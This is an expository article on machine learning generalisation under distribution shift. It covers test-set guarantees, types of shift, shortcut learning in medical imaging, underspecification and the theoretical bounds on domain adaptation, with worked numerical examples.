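# Generalising from Training Data and Modelling the Deployment Environment in Machine Learning

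## What a test score promises and what it leaves out

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers collect past cases together with the correct answers, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers, so nobody has to write out by hand how to recognise a tumour or a fraudulent payment. People then apply the rule to cases whose answers nobody knows yet. Before anyone relies on the rule, engineers can measure fairly easily how well it does on new cases like the old ones. More testing on the original data cannot show whether the cases that turn up in use are like the old ones, because that depends on the hospital, road or market where the rule is used.

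The usual set-up is supervised learning. Each case consists of an input x and a correct answer y. The algorithm takes a set of candidate rules and picks the rule h with the lowest average error on a sample of cases.

As a toy example of the procedure, suppose a clinic wants to predict pneumonia only from whether a patient has a cough. Of every 1,000 past patients, 200 cough, and 80 of those have pneumonia. Of the 800 who do not cough, 20 have it. Only four rules are possible. "Pneumonia if cough" makes 140 mistakes per 1,000 patients (120 coughers without pneumonia and 20 missed cases). "Never pneumonia" makes 100, "always pneumonia" makes 900, and "pneumonia if no cough" makes 860. The algorithm therefore picks "never pneumonia", which is 90% accurate. This is the right answer to the problem as posed, which counts all mistakes equally, but no doctor would want the rule, and a sensible developer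 would weight a missed case more heavily than a false alarm.

Write Err(h; D) for the share of cases in D that the rule h gets wrong. Four versions of D matter:

- Err(h; train) is the training error, on the cases the algorithm learned from.
- Err(h; test) is the test error, on cases the developer set aside and did not use in training.
- Err(h; P) is the error over the whole training distribution P. A distribution records how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs in a given setting, and P belongs to the training domain: the places, times, instruments and people from which the data came.
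- Err(h; Q) is the deployment error, where Q is the distribution in the deployment environment, the conditions in which people actually use the rule.

Symbols vary between papers. For example, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses ε with subscript S (source) for the error under P and subscript T (target) for the error under Q. Users care about Err(h; Q), but developers often have no labelled sample to estimate it from.

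Training error is a poor guide to the other kinds of error. A program that just stores every training case and looks up the answer has zero training error but can only guess on a case it has never seen, as *Generalization in Classification* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out.

### What a held-out test guarantees

The remedy is to split the data and keep part of it away from the algorithm. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. It works under the common assumption that every training, test and deployment case is drawn independently from the same distribution, so that Q = P in the notation above. Textbooks abbreviate this assumption to i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed.

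Under that assumption, each test case is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability e = Err(h; P). Over n independent tosses, the observed share of wrong answers has a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/n), which is never more than 0.5/√n. About 95% of the time, the observed share falls within two standard deviations of e. To know e to within one percentage point with that confidence, a developer therefore needs at most 10,000 test cases, since 2 × 0.5/√10,000 = 0.01.

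That figure relies on an approximation that becomes exact only for very large samples. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, requires somewhat more cases. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000 to guard against a misleading result in one direction. Guarding against both directions takes about 18,400. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

This result is strong because it holds for any distribution P and requires no knowledge of how the rule works inside, but it covers only an average. If one patient in a hundred has a rare condition, a test set of 10,000 includes about 100 such patients, and the margin for that group can be as wide as ten percentage points either way.

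The guarantee also holds only for a rule that the developer fixed before looking at the test set. Someone who tries 20 rules on the same test cases, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score, would have a 64% chance of at least one misleading score if the errors were independent. The risk is higher when each new rule is designed using the last one's result. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found no evidence of such overfitting on a heavily reused question-answering benchmark. The cleanest protection is to hide the test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now runs an evaluation programme on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

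Even "accuracy on the benchmark" can mean two things. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger population. The calculation above concerns generalized accuracy, which still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

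The deployment error splits into parts that show where the guarantee stops:

Err(h; Q) = Err(h; test) + [Err(h; P) − Err(h; test)] + [Err(h; Q) − Err(h; P)]

More test cases shrink the gap between Err(h; P) and Err(h; test), but not the gap between Err(h; Q) and Err(h; P). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes this second gap as the effect of changing distributions. A million test cases would estimate Err(h; P) to within a tenth of a percentage point but would not show how far Err(h; Q) differs from it.

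A model's accuracy can drop steeply between testing and deployment. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and a held-out test on the same samples would have confirmed this. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, so the classifier could have relied on a shortcut, a rule that scores well on such a test without detecting the disease.

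### Three ways for conditions to change

A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Data from P are in-distribution for a rule trained on P, and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution. If the difference can be anything at all, learning is hopeless. Suppose that tomorrow every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat", while the pictures stay the same. Yesterday's labelled pictures and tomorrow's unlabelled ones would look just as they do in a world where nothing had changed. Any repair therefore needs an assumption about what stays fixed, and researchers sort shifts accordingly. The starting point is that a joint distribution factorises in two ways:

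P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how often each answer is correct for a given input. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x | y) is how often each input accompanies a given answer. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays fixed. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays fixed. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, and in its pure form P(x) stays fixed.

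The clinic can suffer any of them:

- **Covariate shift.** It starts to take referrals for chest complaints, and now 600 patients in 1,000 cough. A cougher still has a 40% chance of pneumonia and anyone else a 2.5% chance, which makes 240 + 10 = 250 cases.
- **Label shift.** An outbreak raises the number of pneumonia cases from 100 to 250 per 1,000 patients. The disease looks the same as ever: 80% of those who have it cough, and so do 13.3% of those who do not.
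- **Concept shift.** A health authority widens the definition of pneumonia. The same 200 patients in 1,000 cough, but 170 of them now count as cases, along with 80 of the other 800.

| Setting | Coughers per 1,000 | Pneumonia among coughers | Pneumonia among the rest | Error of "never pneumonia" | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 | 40% | 2.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 40% | 2.5% | 25% | 25% |
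| Label shift | 300 | 67% | 7% | 25% | 15% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 85% | 10% | 25% | 11% |

In all three cases, the deployed rule's error rises from 10% to 25%. Someone who saw only that rise could not tell what caused it, and the repair depends on the cause.

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still right, but the mix of cases has changed. The clinic can correct for this by weighting each old case by Q(x)/P(x), which is 3 for coughers (600/200) and 0.5 for everyone else (400/800). The rule's old mistakes then count as 80 × 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 250 per 1,000, which is exactly the new error rate, calculated without any new diagnoses. In this example reweighting reveals the higher error rate but doesn't improve the rule, because "never pneumonia" is still the best rule based on cough alone. With richer inputs, retraining on the weighted cases can produce a better rule. The method fails if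 some deployment inputs never occurred in training, because their weight would be infinite.

Label shift calls for a different calculation. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to recover the new frequency of each answer from the outputs of an existing predictor, again without new labels. Take "pneumonia if cough" as the predictor. On old data it flags 80% of true cases and 13.3% of the rest; during the outbreak it flags 30% of all patients. If q is the new share of true cases, then 0.8q + 0.133(1 − q) = 0.30, so q = 0.25. With that number the clinic can work out that a cougher now has a 67% chance of pneumonia, switch to "pneumonia if cough" and cut its error to 15%. (The rule "never pneumonia" could not have served as the predictor here, since it gives every patient the same output.)

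Neither method works under concept shift. The input distribution has not changed, so every weight equals 1, and the reweighted error is still 10% when the true error is 25%. Only new labels can reveal the problem. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model estimates. When the change is gradual, a developer can keep updating the existing model with newly labelled cases. After an abrupt change, the developer may have little choice but to collect new labels and train a new model.

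Applying the wrong correction can do more harm than applying none. Suppose the clinic mistakes its chest referrals for an outbreak. The cough predictor flags 60% of patients, and the label-shift equation gives a pneumonia rate of 70%, when the true rate is 25%. The clinic therefore starts diagnosing pneumonia in every patient with a cough, and its error rate rises from 25% to 37%.

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe a similar mistake with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data, but this helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings, and the right fix was to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues argue that the same statistical change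 can have several causes. A change in P(y | x), for example, may come from a change in the disease process, in some unrecorded factor, or in which patients get into the data.

Real shifts also usually combine more than one type. Butler and colleagues consider combined shifts "more common than not" in healthcare. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses a type that includes both covariate and label shift, and notes criticism that neither assumption alone is enough for common tasks. The mix depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs are more common in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changes in P(y | x) are more common in tabular data, because the tables leave out variables that matter. The useful step may then be to find and record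 the missing variable, an option that *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) lists alongside reweighting and collecting new data. Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to stay fixed does so.

### Generalising and modelling the environment

A model generalises, in the sense that a held-out test measures, when it does well on new cases of the same kind. It models the environment when it represents what produces the cases, so that its predictions stay right when conditions change. People use "generalisation" for both, but *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them and treats generalisation from one problem to the next as much harder. Its example of a model that can only do the easier kind predicts human birth rates in Europe from the number of storks. The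 model predicts reasonably well, but it would be useless to a government that tried to raise the birth rate by increasing the number of storks.

The same contrast exists in the clinic, where one program follows the bare rule "never pneumonia". A second program might instead store how common pneumonia is and how often people with and without it cough. Before the outbreak, the two programs make identical predictions, so they score the same on any held-out test from that period. When the outbreak comes, the second program needs only a new pneumonia rate, because everything else it stores remains true. This is a very small model of an environment. It would fail under the wider definition of pneumonia because it contains nothing about how doctors decide what to call pneumonia.

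The standard example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler fitted ellipses to the paths of the planets and could predict their positions almost perfectly, but the ellipses did not explain the orbits or carry over to other problems. Isaac Newton's laws yield Kepler's orbits and a great deal else because, as *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) puts it, they compute the forces at work from the current state of the system. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this example into an experiment on neural networks.

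Curve-fitting is popular for good reasons. Schölkopf and colleagues rank models from purely statistical to fully mechanistic, and they give only the statistical kind an unqualified "yes" for being learnable from data, whereas an intelligent human usually has to devise a set of physical equations. If conditions don't change, the statistical model may be enough.

Conditions can change, though, sometimes because of the model itself. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a lender whose data show that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. The pattern is real and would hold up on held-out data. But once the lender starts approving loans by footwear, applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy.

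## How models come to rely on features specific to their training domain

A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training domain but not reliably elsewhere. The shoes of the lender's applicants and the signs of age in the startup's blood samples are both examples. A shortcut is a rule built on spurious features. A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the answer holds in every environment of interest.

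### When the shortcut is the best rule available

A standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the background helps identify the animal. Suppose the two animals are equally common and the classifier has two clues, shape and background. The animal's shape, often blurred or half hidden, indicates the correct animal in 75% of both training and deployment pictures. The background indicates the correct animal in 90% of training pictures but only 10% of deployment pictures, which come from a region where cows live on dry land and camels on pasture. For a given animal, the errors in the two clues are independent.

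| Per 1,000 pictures | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 675 | 75 |
| Only the background right | 225 | 25 |
| Only the shape right | 75 | 675 |
| Both clues wrong | 25 | 225 |

A clue that is right with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of the animal it points to, and the contributions of independent clues add up. On the training data, shape adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and background adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. When the clues agree, the total is 3.30, which corresponds to a probability of 96%. When they disagree, the log-odds favour the animal the background points to by 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. The best rule on the training data therefore always follows the background, and its accuracy falls from 90% in training to 10% in deployment. A rule that used only shape would be 75% accurate in both.

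The wrong rule would score higher on a held-out test here, by 90% to 75%, and more training pictures would only strengthen the evidence for it. Reweighting the old pictures would not help, because P(y | x) has changed as well as P(x). The classifier's confidence also becomes misleading in deployment. When the clues agree, it still assigns a probability of 96% to its answer, but that answer is right in only 75 of 300 such pictures.

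Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that an algorithm that minimises error in a single environment will exploit any spurious correlation there, because doing so lowers the error. This is too strong, because a spurious correlation may add no information beyond what other features provide. If shape always identified the animal, for example, a classifier could ignore the background without making more errors. Trained networks often use the background anyway, which needs a separate explanation.

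### Shortcuts that the data do not require

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first. This is usually considered a strength because simple rules often generalise well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to test the extent of this bias. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well using that feature alone. The simplest features need only one threshold, while their complex features need several because the two classes alternate in five or seven bands.

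Shuffling a feature's values among the test cases breaks its link to the answer, so the change in performance shows whether a trained network used that feature. In one experiment, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and either kind alone was enough for perfect accuracy. Shuffling all 249 complex features made no difference to the network's performance, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance.

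In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit and reached 100% accuracy. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the vehicles to use.

The bias can even lower accuracy on in-distribution data. When the simple feature was only 95% predictive and every complex feature was 100% predictive, networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95%. Without the simple feature, networks of the same size learned the complex ones perfectly.

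All this evidence comes from artificial data. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features, such as backgrounds, tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply one and rigorously establish the simplicity bias, though only for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can also do harm in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group's cases are harder to fit than another's.

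Simplicity does not fully explain why models rely on spurious features. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks with a core feature that always predicts the label and an equally simple spurious feature that only sometimes does. Classifiers still relied on the spurious feature, and the researchers traced this to two causes.

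The first is geometric. Under some conditions, training moves a classifier towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still put every training case on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more pictures takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more odd cases. A classifier that ignores the background must fit every picture by shape, which takes large weights. A classifier that also uses the background can have smaller weights, because it can classify most pictures by background and needs shape only for the exceptions, the cows on sand and camels on grass.

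For linear classifiers they proved bounds on this effect. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all pictures, and code the background as +1 or −1. The weight w on the background then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then changes the score by 2w, or at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies an ordinary picture that it previously got right by the standard margin of 1. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and w is 0.

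The second cause is gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the current error. At the start, all training pictures have about equal influence. If the background matches the animal with frequency p, the first steps raise the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p = 0.9. Once the classifier fits well, the steps become tiny, so undoing the effect of this early increase takes extremely long. In the simplest case, the max-margin solution gives the background no weight, but the ratio of background weight to shape weight shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. With p = 0.9 and an exponential loss, the ratio is about 0.17 after 1,000 units of time and 0.08 after a million.

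To check this in neural networks, the researchers made a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with an added mark that matched its class and once with a mark that did not. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the geometry, but networks trained on the ten-to-one set relied more on the mark.

### Equal test scores, different models

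An algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Simplicity bias is an example. Often, though, this bias doesn't rule out all but one of them, and which of the remaining rules the model learns depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification means that many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use.

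Their simplest case is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how many days the infection lasts. Cases at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. An infection with β = 0.4 and D = 10 grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 1.3 and D = 1, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But about 40% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 3% in the second. The fitting procedure returns one pair or the other depending on where it starts.

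D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large networks by training the same system many times. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, or in some cases another small detail. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests on them, each probing a specific behaviour that matters in use.

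| System | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Larger image classifier (BiT) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Language model (BERT), matching pronouns to people | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
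| Language model (BERT), rating sentence similarity | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |

Medical systems behaved similarly. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Fifteen copies of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records had similar scores until the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed some laboratory tests. Performance then fell by different amounts in different copies. A similar test on skin conditions gave weaker evidence, because among the larger groups of patients, only one skin type showed variation that was hard to explain by chance.

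Picking the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't solve the problem, because that score was only weakly related to performance on the stress tests. Among 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, for example, the rank correlation between performance on British and "non-British" participants was only 0.135.

On pixelated images, accuracy fell by 56 percentage points on average, and most of the 50 copies scored between about 15% and 25%. Nearly all of the loss was common to every copy, so the seed does not explain it. D'Amour and colleagues reply that their method understates underspecification, because developers also make many larger arbitrary choices, such as the optimiser and the learning rate.

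In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks under many settings. Some networks had almost identical in-distribution accuracy but differed markedly in how well their internal features worked for recognising new classes. Networks did worse on new classes when their representation of each known class varied along fewer dimensions. The researchers then compared older and newer published versions of 20 network designs. The newer versions all had higher accuracy on the original task, but where the older version had the richer geometry, it did better on new classes.

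D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure. In the 75/90/10 example, which is a structural failure, preventing the model from using the background lowers its accuracy on the training distribution by 15 points. When the problem is underspecification, excluding such a feature may not lower accuracy at all. The kidney model performed just as well on ordinary test data when they trained it without its timestamp feature.

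### What networks used in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

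The high internal score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Maps of the influential regions highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. But removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source.

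To test the explanation, the researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With a prevalence of 5% at both, AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 internally and was 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital more predictive of the diagnosis improved the internal score without improving performance in Indiana.

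The Indiana data contained just 39 pneumonia cases, so the external figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Performance fell significantly in only three of five comparisons between internal and external data. The score of 0.815 was also higher than the Indiana scores of networks trained on NIH data alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai data alone (0.756). The evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the network worse in Indiana.

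Many developers of COVID-19 detection models took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. On images from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on outside data, although their positive and negative cases came from the same region.

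DeGrave and colleagues used several methods to find out what the networks relied on:

- **Saliency maps**, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a prediction, picked out the lungs in some images. They also picked out left–right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture.
- **Generative networks**, which the researchers trained to make a negative X-ray look positive and the reverse, changed the lungs in medically plausible ways but also added and removed markers.
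- **Direct edits** tested the suspects. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image moved the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size.

Simpler networks and stricter labels did not close the gap between hospitals, so network complexity and loose labels are less likely to explain it. The researchers warn that some shortcuts also work at outside hospitals. A network can detect a patient's sex and position from an X-ray almost anywhere, and either may be related to the diagnosis. They did not directly measure how much of the networks' performance came from signs of disease, but they infer that it was only a minority, because half was lost at outside hospitals and some shortcuts still worked there.

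Better data collection appears to reduce shortcut learning. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that collecting more images of the same kind does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning, which it names as a major reason why reviewers found so few clinically usable models a year into the pandemic.

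### Which shortcuts form, and when

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to track how models' reliance on shortcuts changes during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that, in a version of the digit task where colour usually matches the class, models rely mainly on colour at first and on the digit's shape only later. That order fits Nagarajan and colleagues' account of the first training steps. The shift to shape is not guaranteed, because randomness in the data can keep the shortcut dominant. Longer training would not help in the 75/90/10 example either, because the background would remain the better clue.

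A network's reliance on a feature depends partly on how many training cases share it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a training step on one example changes the output for others. The kernel separates the learning problem into patterns, and the network learns a pattern faster when its associated number, called an eigenvalue, is larger. When one cluster of similar cases is over-represented, its feature gets a larger eigenvalue and still strongly influences the network after training ends. This held even when the researchers controlled the margin, so the margin cannot be the only major cause. They proved these results for linear networks and found the same pattern in experiments with two nonlinear ones.

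A repair that targets a single part of a network may miss much of the problem. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer. It found that shortcut learning was spread throughout the network. The early layers mainly encoded the spurious feature, while the later layers mainly lost the core feature.

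### When a spurious feature is good evidence

It is fair to object that a correlation is legitimate evidence as long as it holds. Doctors use context too, and a patient at Mount Sinai really was more likely to have pneumonia than a patient at NIH. In the cow and camel example, a model does better by following the background than by following shape if the background is right in more than 75% of deployment pictures, so a drop from 90% to 80% would not justify a change. Suppose instead that the background will either stay at 90% or reverse to 10%, with probability q of reversal. Following it then gives an expected accuracy of 0.9 − 0.8q, which is above 0.75 if q is below about 19%. D'Amour and colleagues accept that whether their kidney model's reliance on the pattern of laboratory orders matters depends on how stable that pattern is where people use the model.

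This defence fails when the correlation depends on the judgement that the model is supposed to supply. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. In use, the classifier would help doctors make that judgement, so the ink would not be there yet. Zech and colleagues warn of a similar problem with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of the condition show the chest tube that treats it, so a network that relies on tubes could miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

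A stable correlation can also be of little use to whoever reads the result. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might assign a higher probability of pneumonia to any image from a portable scanner, since staff use those for sicker patients. Such a network might generalise well, but the doctor who ordered the scan already knows how sick the patient is. If she treats the score as independent evidence from the lungs, she counts the severity of the patient's illness twice.

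Accuracy is not a reason to keep a feature when the model is equally accurate without it, as the kidney model was without timestamps. BERT's accuracy on pronouns was likewise almost unrelated to its reliance on gender stereotypes, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

Where there is a real trade-off, nobody can judge whether the correlation will last until the developer knows that the model uses the feature, which can be hard to notice. One of Zech and colleagues' networks separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The researchers had to look through the images themselves to see that the emergency department's scanners stored pictures with the colours inverted.

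## What must hold for accuracy to carry over to new conditions

Whether a model stays accurate in new conditions depends on how those conditions relate to the training conditions. Learning theorists have tried to identify which relations are sufficient and which are necessary for any algorithm.

### A bound on the deployment error

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no questions and to a set H of candidate rules, such as every rule that a given network design can represent. For every rule h in H,

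Err(h; Q) ≤ Err(h; P) + ½ div(P, Q) + λ

- Err(h; P) is the error under the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates.
- div(P, Q) is a divergence between the training and deployment inputs. Take two rules in H and find how often they give different answers, once on training inputs and once on deployment inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2.
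- λ is the best joint error, the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest joint error. When h gets a deployment case wrong, either h* gets it wrong too or the two rules disagree, so Err(h; Q) is at most Err(h*; Q) plus the rate at which they disagree in deployment. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ div(P, Q) higher than in training. In training, the two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens in at most Err(h; P) + Err(h*; P) of cases. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in training and deployment.

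In the cow and camel example, suppose H contains only two rules, one that follows the background and one that follows the shape. They disagree on 30% of the training pictures and 70% of the deployment pictures, so ½ div(P, Q) = 0.40. The shape rule has the lowest joint error, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The bound for the background rule is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.00, and its actual deployment error is 0.90. The developer could measure the 0.10 and the 0.40 before deployment, but the joint error depends on deployment labels. A developer who left out the joint error would expect a deployment error of at most 0.50.

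The main attraction of this divergence is that counting disagreements requires no labels. A stricter measure would compare how often P and Q produce inputs in every possible set. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that this measure can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it includes differences that could not affect any rule in H. They show that a developer can estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and converting its error into an estimate. Zech and colleagues in effect trained such a classifier, a network that recognised the hospital from an X-ray. It was wrong on at most 0.05% of images from either Mount Sinai or NIH, so half the divergence between the two is close to 1 for networks of that kind. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about a model trained at one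 hospital and used at the other.

The best joint error, λ, is harder to estimate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that doing so usually requires at least some labelled deployment data. According to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), λ is also intractable to compute for most practical sets of rules, and it makes the bound very loose in many cases. That paper proposes a bound that replaces λ with the difference between the right answers in the two settings. This difference is easier to interpret, but measuring it also requires deployment labels.

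### What no algorithm can do without

The bound covers even the simplest method, which picks the rule with the lowest training error and ignores the deployment inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee good accuracy in deployment when the divergence or the best joint error is large, even if it uses a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. This holds even under covariate shift, where the right answer for any given input stays the same.

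One of their constructions works like a street of 100 houses. The training data cover the odd-numbered houses, none of which has gas heating, and people will use the rule on the even-numbered houses, all of which have it. Each candidate rule is a cut-off: houses below a certain number have gas and the others do not. Any stretch of the street contains nearly equal shares of the odd and the even houses, so ½ div(P, Q) is only 0.02. No house occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds. The best cut-off on the training data gets every odd house right and every even house wrong. Another cut-off gets every even house right, but none does well on both sets, and λ is 1.

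The argument extends to all algorithms if we add a second world in which none of the even-numbered houses has gas. The training data and the list of even-numbered houses are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm produces the same rule in both. That rule's deployment errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in one of them the error is at least 50%. Neither more training data nor more unlabelled deployment inputs would help.

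A large divergence can do the same damage when λ is small. Suppose all but a few of the odd-numbered houses on another street have gas, the exceptions are near the far end, and people will use the rule only on the even-numbered houses beyond them. Whether or not those even-numbered houses have gas, some cut-off makes few mistakes in training and none in deployment. But the right cut-off is different in each case, and the training data do not show which one it is.

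The covariate shift assumption therefore cannot replace a small divergence or a small λ, and it is unnecessary when both hold. It is also hard to refute, because exactly the same photograph or medical record rarely appears in both training and deployment, so almost any pattern of answers is consistent with it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct two tasks with the same training data in which reweighting the cases repairs the rule in one task and ruins it in the other.

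These worst-case results show that every algorithm fails on some task that meets the stated conditions. An algorithm could still succeed on most such tasks, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues take it as obvious that animals, people and programs often do adapt. Few real streets alternate like the one above, but ruling out such cases requires an assumption that no one can test using the training data or unlabelled deployment inputs.

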